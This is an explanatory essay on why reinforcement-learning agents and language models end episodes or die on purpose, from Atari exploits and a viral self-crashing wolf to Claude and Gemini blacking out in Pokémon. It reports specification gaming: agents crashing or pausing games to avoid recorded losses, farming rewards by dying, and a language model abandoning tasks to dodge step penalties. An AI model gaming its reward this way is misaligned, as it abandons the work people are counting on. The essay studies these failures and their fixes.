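The second exploit in *Back to Basics* is certainly a bug, and doesn't involve dying. The agent completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. The game fails to move on to the second round, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode's time limit. TechSpot's article *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reported that Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, said this "certainly doesn't look right". He doubted that the arcade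 version would do the same.

The two exploits are easy to confuse from the scores. After five hours of training, the three main runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first average fits the blinking bug, which the network triggered in only 8 of its 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run produced the jumping routine. If it was one of the two lower-scoring runs, the routine didn't score unusually well, since a standard agent trained by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues averaged between 15,000 and 19,000 points.

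### Why the same reset can repel or attract

Some agents receive rewards for novelty instead of points. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. A network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. As a place became familiar, the predictions improved and the reward there shrank.

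The researchers also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it reveals too much about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent with this signal can score highly just by learning to stay alive. If the rewards were negative, it would instead learn to die as soon as possible. Without the signal, a game over was, for the agent, just a move from one place in the game to another.

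The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues attribute this to death sending the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, a game over replaces a half-broken wall, whose patterns keep changing, with the same complete wall every time. One could test this explanation directly by starting each game somewhere new and seeing whether the agents still avoided dying.

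*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a second paper that year from an overlapping team, combined a curiosity reward with the game's score. The team had to decide whether each reward should keep counting after a game over, and argued that the curiosity reward should. They imagine a player called Alice attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over reduced all her future reward to zero, she would be too cautious, because her real loss is the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game.

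Counting the score in the same way would create a different problem, because an agent could find a reward near the start, get a game over on purpose and repeat this endlessly. The researchers warned that this could happen and designed their agent to prevent it.

A made-up game shows why the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. A gem worth 100 points is 20 steps from the start, and another 300 points are 200 steps beyond the gem. The agent can always reach a game over in 5 steps, and the game then restarts. The example ignores discounting.

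- If the score counts across game overs, taking the gem and dying earns 100 points every 25 steps, or 4 per step. Collecting everything before dying earns 400 points every 225 steps, or less than 2 per step. The agent should keep dying at the gem.
- If the score stops counting at game over, dying at the gem earns 100 points in total and playing on earns 400. The agent should play on.
- Suppose instead that the reward is for novelty and equals 1/√n on the nth visit to a place, a formula that some earlier researchers used. By the 10,000th game, all 20 steps to the gem are worth a total of 0.2, while each unexplored step beyond it is worth 1. The agent should play on.

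A game over puts the gem back, but the path to it is no longer new to the agent. This is another case of carry-over, though here the agent's own learning survives the reset.

Burda and colleagues therefore gave their agent two value estimates, one for curiosity rewards, which continued past a game over, and one for the score, which stopped there, and added them together. The agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Letting curiosity continue past game overs led the agents to explore more rooms but made little difference to their average score. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software collection of such methods, still includes this form of curiosity reward.

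Curiosity doesn't always keep an agent away from danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or walked between laser gates. The researchers suggest such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach. The curiosity reward also rose sharply at several points where the agent lost a life. Death is unattractive to such an agent only when both the death and what follows it have become familiar.

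Other researchers later removed the need to play back through familiar ground. The method in "First return, then explore" relied on software that could save an Atari game and reload it at any time, according to UBC Computer Science's *Atari game* (2021). The agent first returns to an interesting place it has already found, then explores. Because the researchers supplied the reset, the agent didn't need to die to get one.

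### Whether the score was at fault

One response to Road Runner and Q\*bert is that the agents did exactly what the score rewarded, so any fault lies with the score. Machado and colleagues similarly note that in Atari games generally, an agent can raise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues call such behaviour optimal by the benchmark's standards but "uninteresting to humans".

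This response works well for Q\*bert. The game rewards players for luring Coily off the pyramid, and people who wanted a high score found much the same trick. The response works less well for Road Runner. Later programs scored at least ten times as much, so the agent was stuck in a poor strategy even by the measure it was trained on.

The training setup also helped make these deaths rewarding. Ending training episodes at each lost life would have made the Road Runner replay worthless to the agent without changing the game's points. It would also have made the Q\*bert routine worthless if the jump really loses a life, but otherwise would have had no effect. Clipping the rewards would have made luring an enemy to its death worth no more than changing a single cube. But clipping also hides real differences in value, and an agent whose episodes end at every death cannot learn any strategy that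 spans several lives, including the legitimate ones that Chrabaszcz and colleagues hoped to find.

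## Agents that end the episode to escape penalties

The agents in Road Runner and Q\*bert gained from losing lives because play continued afterwards. An agent can also gain by ending the episode if it is likely to lose points on every further step. The best-known example is a simulated wolf that killed itself instead of hunting sheep.

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, describes a game in which AI wolves gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for every second they took. The designers trained the wolves for 20,000 iterations and noticed that they were getting worse at hunting. The wolves had learned to run into a rock, which killed them and stopped the time penalties.

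The penalty for hitting a rock equals the penalty for 10 seconds of chasing. In a 20-second game, a wolf that chases the whole time and catches nothing loses 2 points, while one that crashes immediately loses about 1. ChinAI doesn't give a time limit, but crashing immediately loses fewer points than chasing without a catch under any limit over 10 seconds. Waiting to crash adds to the loss. In the 20-second game, a wolf that crashes after 10 seconds loses 2 points, the same as if it had chased to the end and caught nothing.

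### Whether the wolf was right to give up

The story went viral in China, where many people saw their own burnout in the wolf. One person compared the sheep to promotions and marriages that never come. But one of the designers, Sdust, said in a video that the main problem had been too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more.

Hunting can be worthwhile even if it rarely succeeds. Suppose a successful hunt takes 10 seconds and scores 9, while a failed one scores −2. A wolf that succeeds with probability p then has an expected score of 9p − 2(1 − p) = 11p − 2, which is better than the −1 for crashing immediately whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A barely trained wolf may well succeed less often than that, in which case crashing is the better choice. But a wolf that crashes immediately gets no practice at hunting, so its success rate stays below 9%. The Road Runner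 agent was stuck on level 1 in much the same way.

ChinAI's subtitle calls the wolf "misspecified", which suggests that the rewards were wrong. If Sdust is right, the rewards favoured hunting all along and the wolf had not yet learned enough to benefit. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how to tell these two problems apart with a teaching tool in which an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a goal worth 10 points. Two squares are pits that end the episode. The agent loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step, and the discount factor is 0.95. It normally loses 10 points for falling into a pit, but students can change this. If they set the pit's reward to +5 or +20, the agent dives into pits.

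Diving into a pit is the best policy only if the pit reward exceeds about 7.8, and only the +20 setting does. From the starting square, the goal is eight steps away and worth 6.38 after discounting and step penalties. The nearest pit is four steps away. With a pit reward of +5, diving is worth 4.00, so an agent that dives has not explored enough to learn that the goal is better. With a reward of +20, diving is worth 16.86, so more training would not stop the agent from doing it.

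Jueng's grid is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly and compare the agent's policy with it. For the wolf, the main evidence is that it recovered after more training, which is good evidence as long as the designers did not change the rewards at the same time.

The same calculation applies to a language model that can stop working on a task at any step. Suppose its training gives it 1 point for solving a task and deducts 0.01 per step, and a proper attempt takes 50 steps. Giving up on the first step scores −0.01, while an attempt with probability p of success scores p − 0.5 on average, so the model scores higher by giving up on any task it would solve less than 49% of the time. Giving up is sensible if the steps really cost the developer that much. If the developer only meant to discourage rambling, the model will abandon tasks it was supposed to try and get no practice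 at them.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A time penalty can look harmless because it is the same on every step, whatever the agent does. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps. The new return is

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹),

which is simply G + cT without discounting. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The same holds for a discounted task that never ends, where the extra amount is always c/(1 − γ). But if the agent can influence T, a positive c gives it a reason to last longer and a negative c gives it a reason to finish sooner.

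In Jueng's grid, with its normal pit penalty of 10, subtracting more than about 5.04 from every reward makes falling into a pit the best policy from the starting square, because the pit ends the episode four steps sooner than the goal. Adding more than about 0.63 makes it best never to reach the goal, provided nothing else ends the episode. The first threshold is much larger because a pit saves the agent only four steps, while avoiding the goal can prolong the episode forever.

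The constant changes the agent's behaviour because it stops when the episode does. The designer has moved all the other rewards up or down, but everything after termination still counts as zero. One repair is to keep applying the constant after the episode ends. If the wolf's designers had kept deducting 0.1 points a second from a dead wolf until the 20 seconds were up, a wolf that crashed immediately would have lost 3 points, and one that ran out of time would have lost 2. Wolves would still have had a reason to hurry, as long as catching a sheep stopped the deductions. Raising the crash penalty above 2 points would also have worked, but only for games of that length, because a wolf that runs out of time in a 60-second game loses 6.

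A student team's plan for Pac-Man had the same two elements. Perez's *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life* lists rewards for eating pellets and ghosts, and punishments for getting captured and for "living too long", which was meant to make Pac-Man finish levels quickly. The team intended to try various values. If a capture ends the episode, the punishment for it has to be larger than the total of the penalties for living that could still follow. Otherwise a Pac-Man that cannot reach any more pellets does better by letting a ghost catch it.

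### Keeping a loss off the record

In other games the penalty comes only with defeat, so an agent can avoid it by ending the game before it loses. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such behaviour, includes a strategy game for which Salge and colleagues bred computer players in 2008. Players that lost were more likely to be "killed", meaning removed from the breeding pool, and several developed ways to crash the game. They didn't need to foresee the benefit, because a player that happened to crash a game it was losing was more likely to survive and pass the habit on.

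The list also describes a program called PlayFun, which paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Crashing a game stops it before a loser emerges, and pausing it postpones the loss forever. In both cases the designer can close the gap by treating an unfinished game as a defeat. (PlayFun also died on purpose in Bubble Bobble to reach the place where it would reappear, which is reset-seeking.)

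*Trial without Error* reports that the Road Runner agent killed itself on level 1 to earn points by replaying the level. The list also includes this agent, but says it kills itself "to avoid losing in level 2", which would make this another escape from a penalty. On the paper's account, the agent would have had the same reason to die even if there were no penalty for losing on level 2, as long as it could still replay level 1.

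### Shaping and the final state

When a goal is hard to find by chance, designers often add rewards for progress towards it, a practice called shaping. This can go wrong even when the agent has no way to end the episode. One agent on the list, which was learning to ride a simulated bicycle, received a reward for getting closer to a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal.

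In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of shaping that avoids this. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses it to help a simulated cleaning robot find dirt. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

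F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

If we ignore discounting, the agent gains a point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses a point for each metre it moves away, so riding in a circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping doesn't change the best policy, whatever potential function the designer chooses.

The proof depends on a cancellation. Each state's potential counts once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to

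γᵀφ(final state) − φ(starting state).

The starting potential is the same for every policy, but the final potential depends on the policy if the agent can choose where or when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires the potential to be zero at every terminal state.

The wolf's game shows what happens without this. Suppose the wolf starts 10 metres from a sheep that stays still, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and there is no discounting. The total scores are:

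| What the wolf does | No shaping | Shaping, final potential kept | Shaping, final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the sheep after 10 seconds | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Crashes at once, 10 metres from the sheep | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Crashes after 5 seconds, 2 metres from the sheep | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Chases for 20 seconds and ends 5 metres away | −2 | 3 | 8 |

If the final potential stays in the sum, a wolf that cannot catch the sheep does best by running most of the way to it and then crashing. Setting the final potential to zero adds 10 to every outcome and restores the original order, so crashing at once is again better than a failed hunt. With this change, shaping can help a wolf find the best policy faster, but it cannot change whether a crash scores higher than a failed hunt.

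The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens early in training. With the final potential at zero, a wolf that crashes on its first step receives 9 points, while a step towards the sheep earns about 1. If all its estimates started at zero, crashing then looks better than anything else it has tried. The designer can avoid this by using 10 minus the distance as the potential and keeping the final potential at zero. The best policy is the same, but a crash on the first step now scores −1.

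Osei's robot cannot end an episode early, because every episode lasts 40 steps. It can still affect where it finishes, but a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the final potential to about an eighth of its value.

Osei considers ending episodes early as a safeguard. The robot should carry dirt to a bin, but its sensor also counts dirt as dealt with if the robot covers it with a rug. The robot can also cheat by picking dirt up and never delivering it. Osei proves that the sensor's count equals the number of real deliveries plus the number of cheats. If the episode stops after K cheats, the number of deliveries is therefore at least the sensor's count minus K.

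This guarantee doesn't prevent the robot from ending the episode early. With K = 1, it could cover the first patch of dirt it reaches and end the episode. The sensor's count would be 1, the number of deliveries would be 0, and the guarantee would hold. In Osei's game the robot would lose the chance to earn more, so it has little reason to do this. If a designer added a large enough penalty for time, the robot would do better by cheating to end the episode early.

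### Rewards learned from examples

When a program also learns the reward function, the same bias can appear without anyone choosing it. In a common form of imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's actions from an expert's. For each action, it estimates the probability D that the expert took it, and the agent earns more when D is higher. Some versions use the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, while others use log D, which is always negative.

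*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) pointed out that positive rewards favour staying alive and negative rewards favour ending the episode early, regardless of what the expert did. In an undiscounted task that the expert finishes in five steps, the discriminator can't distinguish a perfect imitator from the expert, so D is 0.5 on every step.

- With the positive reward, perfect imitation earns 0.69 per step and 3.47 in total. An agent that wanders about so badly that D is only 0.1 earns 0.105 per step, and overtakes the perfect imitator after 33 steps.
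- With the negative reward, perfect imitation earns −3.47. An agent that ends the episode on its first step earns −3.00, even if the discriminator is 95% sure that the action was not the expert's.

A researcher might easily miss this problem when the task is to keep a simulated robot running and a fall ends the episode. Positive rewards then encourage the robot to stay upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing useful, so the method looks better than it is but fails on tasks the agent has to finish.

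Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by continuing each episode after its end. The expert's recordings and the agent's attempts both move into an extra "absorbing state" that they never leave. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other, so ending an episode no longer has a value of zero by default. An agent that crashes early spends more time in the absorbing state than the expert did, which helps the discriminator distinguish it from the expert. An agent that wanders about never reaches that state and misses the rewards that the expert's behaviour would have earned. The fix for the wolf, which deducts points after its death, works on the same principle.

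This change let the researchers use one method on different tasks without adjusting the reward for each. Their method also needed about a tenth as much practice as earlier ones on average, though this reduction came from reusing old experience rather than from the absorbing state.

An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018, using a reward learned from people's judgements, appeared to be biased towards survival. In Montezuma's Revenge, it climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that the learned reward function repeatedly gave the agent points for being in a promising position, whereas completing the level would end the game and all further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays forever and receives 0.02 points a step gets a discounted total of 2, so a single reward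 for finishing would have to be larger than 2 to make finishing the better choice.

The list of specification gaming examples offers a simpler explanation, that the learned reward came too early, for an action that only seemed to lead to the key. If so, the agent might have stayed on the ladder even if the game had continued after it took the key. In the detective game Private Eye, a similar agent moved left and right under a suspect's window, collecting learned reward without making the arrest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* treats that as a separate kind of error. So an agent that avoids finishing may only have found an easy source of learned reward. Researchers could test whether the ending matters by letting the game continue after the key and seeing whether the agent leaves the ladder.

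### When time runs out

A time limit ends an episode no matter what the agent does. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes limits that are part of the task from limits that researchers impose to keep training manageable.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. For example, a wolf with no hope of catching a sheep and 15 seconds left would lose 1.5 points by chasing but only 1 by crashing, so it should crash. With 5 seconds left, it would lose only 0.5 by chasing, so it should keep chasing. If the wolf is in exactly the same place both times and can't observe the remaining time, it has to choose the same action and will be wrong in one of the two cases. Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observations.

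If the time limit exists only for training, the agent's estimate of future rewards should continue past it, as the Farama Foundation also advises. Suppose the wolf will eventually have to hunt for as long as it takes, but researchers stop each training game after 8 seconds and treat the cutoff as a true ending. A wolf that expects to keep failing then expects to lose less than 0.8 points, so it never has a reason to crash. If the estimate instead continues past the cutoff, with a discount factor of 0.99 per second, failing forever is worth −0.1/0.01 = −10, and crashing is much better.

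Correcting the mistake would therefore make this wolf more likely to kill itself, because the old formula happened to prevent the crashes by leaving out future penalties. If the rewards were positive, the same mistake would leave out future gains instead, and the agent would take too little care to stay alive. A researcher who corrects how the code handles time limits should also check whether the rewards still favour finishing the task.

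### Death for an ideal agent

The wolf crashed partly because it was a poor hunter. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ask what an agent without such limitations would do. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove theorems about it.

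After each action, the agent normally receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. In this model, death means that no percept arrives. The agent is defined as a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so without a percept it can never act again. If the probabilities of the possible percepts after an action add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. Mathematicians call a set of probabilities that may add up to less than 1 a semimeasure.

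The agent calculates the value of an action by multiplying each possible future reward by the probability of receiving it and adding up the results. After an action that is certain to kill the agent, all those probabilities are zero, so death has a value of zero without anyone having to assign it. The researchers prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a terminal state of the kind Murphy defines.

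Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, because some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when it can, because every other action is worth less than zero. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent can expect 0.9 on every step. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the agent can expect only −0.1 per step and should die at the first opportunity.

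Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's behavior if it were sure to live forever. It matters here because the value of death stays at zero while the value of everything else falls. The designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state to the model, with its own reward, and subtracting 1 from that reward too.

The wolf's game violates some of the theorems' assumptions. For example, a fatal action in the model brings no final reward, because rewards are part of percepts and a dead agent receives none. A crash penalty therefore has to arrive one step before death. With this penalty, a wolf with no chance of success and 5 seconds left should stay alive even though it faces only negative rewards, because the penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1 for crashing.

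The theorems also assume that some action gives the agent a value other than zero, because otherwise the agent could be indifferent between living and dying. They cover only rewards that all have the same sign. A wolf can gain 10 or lose 1, so the sign of its rewards doesn't determine what it should do, and it has to estimate its chances, as in the 9% calculation.

Martin and his co-authors suggest that the choice of reward range could serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, before it could become more dangerous. They admit that an agent seeking its own death would be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to die. A designer would also have to keep the agent from finding anything that made its rewards positive.

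AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can come to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose one environment kills the agent with a probability of 10% on every step, and another is identical except that the agent never dies. If the agent starts out thinking the two equally likely and survives 20 steps, it should be about 89% sure that it is in the safe one. It will then put its risk of dying on the next step at about 1%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Only its own death could count as evidence against the safe environment, and it cannot learn from that. The researchers prove that AIXI's estimate of this risk eventually falls to zero along the path it actually takes. An agent that wanted to die and had survived 20 attempts by one method would therefore greatly underestimate how likely that method was to work.

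AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried would kill it. If it has always stayed away from a cliff, its survival is no evidence about whether it would survive a jump.

An ideal agent has to know which action is fatal before it can choose to die. In ordinary training, a network can learn this from earlier deaths. When a wolf ran into a rock, the training program recorded the penalty and adjusted the network that would control the next wolf.

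## Language models that black out on purpose in Pokémon

Unlike the wolf, a language model playing a video game usually has a fixed network that its deaths don't change. It relies on what it read in training, what it sees on the screen and its own notes. In 2025, two such models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, lost on purpose in Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player collects creatures and sends them into battle. They were trying to escape places where they were stuck, or thought they were.

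### The blackout rule

A Pokémon that runs out of health faints, and when the player's whole team has fainted, the player "blacks out". Bulbapedia's *Black out* compares this to a game over, but the player respawns with a fully healed team at the last Pokémon Center they used, a building that heals Pokémon for free. A player who has never used a Center goes home instead. The player keeps their items, badges and experience, but loses half their money in the earliest games, including Red, Blue and Yellow.

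Each blackout halves the player's cash, so repeated blackouts cost less each time. A player with 3,000 loses 1,500 in the first blackout but only about 47 in the sixth. A player who spends all their cash beforehand loses nothing.

Speedrunners can choose the destination in advance because it depends on the last Center they used. They heal where they want to reappear, do whatever the route requires, and then lose. They can also choose a destination by not healing. In a tool-assisted run of Pokémon Yellow that takes 9 minutes and 52 seconds, described on TASVideos, the player dies to warp to Pallet Town, where the game begins. An older route that used the Center in Viridian City was about 7 seconds slower. The two routes also differ in where the player catches an extra Pokémon, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the death.

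The designers of some later games blocked one such warp. In Gold and Silver, the player collects an egg early on and then has to fight a rival on the way home. A player who blacked out with the egg before using any Center would have landed at home and skipped the fight. According to Bulbapedia, the game sends the player to the Center in Cherrygrove City instead, so the player still has to fight the rival.

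### Claude in Mt. Moon

David Hershey of Anthropic started connecting Claude to Pokémon Red in June 2024 as a side project. In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing the game. In MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), Hershey describes giving Claude three tools. One pressed buttons, another moved the character to a chosen spot on the screen, and the third edited a "knowledge base" of notes that Claude could always see. After each button press, Claude received a screenshot and a few facts from the game's memory, such as its location.

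Claude took 16,884 actions in about the first three days, far more than could fit in its context window, so every 30 actions it replaced the record of its actions with a summary. It had to save anything it needed for longer in the knowledge base, and nobody checked whether those entries were true.

Mt. Moon is a cave near the start of the game. The player enters on the west side, close to a Pokémon Center, and comes out on the east side, on the way to Cerulean City. The road is called Route 4 on both sides of the mountain.

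The first run, which was little more than a trial, ended in Cerulean City after Claude had filled its notes with false information and kept searching the city's southern wall for a way out.

In the second run, according to viewers of the stream, the road's name misled Claude. It knew that Route 4 led to Cerulean City and concluded that it could get there from the western half without crossing the cave. When it wandered into Mt. Moon anyway, it made its team faint to return to the Center outside the entrance, then resumed looking for a path that doesn't exist. It sometimes did this after making substantial progress towards the real exit. A second copy of Claude reviewing the first one's play eventually identified the loop, and Claude then crossed the cave and reached Cerulean City. One viewer counted 69 hours in the area and another counted 78.

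In the third run, Claude was trying to cross Mt. Moon. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* reports that it intentionally made all its Pokémon faint to escape the cave and reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave, wrongly concluding that it had got through. It could not have used the Center in Cerulean City yet, so the blackout must have returned it to the western side, and it still had to cross the cave, now without its notes.

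*On getting unstuck*, an essay on what people can learn from Claude's failures, similarly says that Claude thought a blackout might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, supplied the essay's list of Claude's mistakes, so the list is weaker evidence than reports from people who watched the stream. But the explanation fits what Claude did in the third run, since a player who expected to land beyond the cave might well take arriving somewhere unfamiliar as a sign that the blackout had worked.

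The blackouts therefore didn't help in either run. In the second run, Claude was wrong about where it needed to go, although it correctly predicted where it would reappear. In the third, it knew its destination but misidentified the place where it had reappeared.

A weak false belief is enough to make such a death look worthwhile. Suppose Claude expects to need 10 more hours to find the exit on foot, or 12 hours if it starts again from the entrance. Making the team faint takes half an hour. If Claude thinks there is a probability q that it will reappear in Cerulean City, it should expect a blackout to take

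0.5 + 12(1 − q) hours,

which is less than 10 whenever q is above about 21%. The true value of q is zero, so each blackout actually wastes two and a half hours. A single attempt should correct the belief, but only if the player recognises where it has landed and writes that down. Claude's notes survive a blackout, so a false conclusion survives too.

### Gemini and false notes

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, describes the same behaviour in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project that independent developer Joel Zhang built for Gemini to play Pokémon Blue. The report says that the model's "black-out" strategy, making its team faint instead of trying to leave an area, can result from "context poisoning". In context poisoning, false statements about the game spread through the text the model works from.

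Such statements could persist in several parts of Gemini's set-up. The model kept a list of goals, summarised its actions every 100 turns and compressed those summaries every 1,000. A second copy of Gemini, meant to catch errors, read the same material every 25 turns and criticised the first copy's play. The report lists both this critic and the goals among the causes of Gemini's fixations. In Claude's second run, however, the critic broke the loop.

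One of Gemini's false beliefs came from later remakes of the game, in which a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for tea. In Pokémon Blue, the guard wants a drink from a vending machine, but Gemini spent many hours looking for tea, which that version doesn't contain. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several such mistakes. Comparing the number of deliberate blackouts in the two runs would be one way to test Google's explanation, although the runs differed in other ways. The report's remark about poisoning is general and doesn't establish what caused any particular blackout.

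The report also gets the rule slightly wrong when it says a blackout takes the player to the nearest Pokémon Center. It actually takes the player to the last one used. The difference matters in Mt. Moon because, if the report were right, a player near the eastern exit might expect to come back in Cerulean City, and blacking out would be a good plan.

Gemini also made one unusual escape that worked. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, it got stuck on a tile that a human could have left by pressing buttons quickly, because Zhang's software pressed them too slowly. Gemini spent four hours trying to walk out, use an escape rope and dig before having one of its Pokémon fly it to a town. The report calls this reasoning especially impressive, partly because the situation can't arise in normal play and so could not have been in the training data. Like blacking out, flying to a town abandons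 the local problem by moving the player somewhere else, but here Gemini was right that it had no other way out.

The lost money can also matter much later. The player pays 500 to enter the Safari Zone and has 500 steps to find what they need. Gemini took 17 attempts in its first run, which would cost 8,500 at that price. Each earlier blackout would have halved the money available for those attempts, unless the player earned it back. A model that compares only the walk ahead with the walk from the Center doesn't account for the lost money.

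### A creative plan or a mistake

Engadget calls the fainting in Mt. Moon one of Claude's "more novel solutions" and presents it as evidence that the new model was better at trying different strategies. Google's report treats the same behaviour as a symptom of error.

Engadget's article is based on an interview with Hershey, but the phrase is the reporter's. Hershey's comments fit Google's view at least as well. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent less time stuck on assumptions than earlier models, but would still spend hours "making dumb decisions" because of a guess it had made.

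Both descriptions can be true, because a plan can be original and still rest on a false belief. But it is less clear that Claude's plan was original. *a year late claude finally beats pokemon*, an account of Claude's later attempts, says that every language model has clearly read walkthroughs of Pokémon Red, since Claude and Gemini both recall details from them. Claude may have learned from speedrunners to travel by blacking out and missed that the player must use the right Center first, but these accounts don't settle whether it did.

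The evidence that the blackouts were deliberate is much stronger. Claude wrote a paragraph of reasoning, visible to viewers, before each button press. Stated reasons can leave out the real cause of a choice, but here Claude's actions matched them, and in the second run it repeated the plan many times.

Changing what a blackout achieves would give further evidence and distinguish the two errors. Suppose someone had truthfully told Claude that a blackout would return it to the western entrance. In the third run, Claude should then have stopped blacking out on purpose, because it wanted to reach the eastern side. In the second run, it should have continued, because it wanted to be at the western entrance. To stop the blackouts in the second run, someone would have had to correct Claude's belief about where Route 4 led.

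Later versions of Claude had an easier way out of caves, a move called Dig that takes the player outside immediately without anyone fainting. Viewers quoted in *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* say that earlier Claudes used Dig when they were confused and then lost hours of progress, because leaving also reset the cave's puzzles. This suggests that the models' goal was to get out and that fainting was only one way to do it, although the viewers were comparing different models in different set-ups.

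Claude Opus 4.7, which finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, happened never to have Dig. When it found the item that teaches the move, none of its Pokémon could learn it, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thought the lack of Dig had helped considerably, but another thought Dig would at worst have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the puzzles and could quickly solve them again.

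Claude blacked out on purpose in Mt. Moon because it was mistaken about the game. This wasn't specification gaming, since the blackouts didn't exploit a badly written score, and they set Claude back by any measure of progress. An agent that has learned from thousands of deaths is unlikely to make this kind of mistake, because it would have experienced what usually happens after it dies.

### How current models play

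Several models have now finished an early Pokémon game. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game later that year in 6,470 steps. Opus 4.7 finished late, partly because Anthropic gave it less help. An earlier comparison, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, reported that Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000 or so and was nearly twice as far through the game. It still concluded that the models' tools differed too much to tell which one played better.

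By early 2026, Gemini had also finished the game with roughly as little help as Claude. Some people have since given models even less help. The blogger qingze has published notes on Claude Fable 5 playing Pokémon Sapphire and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, playing Pokémon FireRed, both using only what was on the screen.

Newer models are also better at noticing that they are stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, although it later spent more than 50,000 in an office building because it kept ignoring a key on the floor. Opus 4.7 changes its approach sooner, but it often left a dungeon it could have finished, did something else and came back, so it spent a lot of time travelling.

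Opus 4.7 also learned from at least one defeat. After narrowly losing the final battle of the game, it bought healing items and items that revive fainted Pokémon, and it remembered to use one in the rematch. The loss helped because Opus 4.7 acted on what it had learned, and there is no sign that it lost on purpose.

### Blackouts against the clock

Since so many models can finish these games, researchers have started to measure how fast they play. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, timed models on nine games. In Pokémon Blue, the model has to win the first gym badge, which comes after 13 earlier milestones, and its score is the number of frames it takes. Three models got there when playing from screenshots:

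| Player | Frames to the first badge | Time at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 min 14 s | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 min 27 s | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 78 min 45 s | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 132 min 32 s | 11.8 |

The frame count keeps running during a blackout. In the first version of the paper, from September 2026, Fujinuma and colleagues attributed much of Opus 5's lost time to two blackouts, one in Viridian Forest and one in the gym where it won the badge. Both blackouts appear to have been ordinary defeats, so even Opus 5, the fastest of these models, was losing time to blackouts rather than using them as shortcuts.

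The researchers also tested whether models could improve a finished run. They gave each model the full list of Opus 5's button presses and up to 200 attempts to edit it. After each attempt, the software replayed the edited list and showed the model how many frames the run took. The September version reports that Kimi K3 made a large improvement at around the 90th attempt by avoiding the blackout in the gym.

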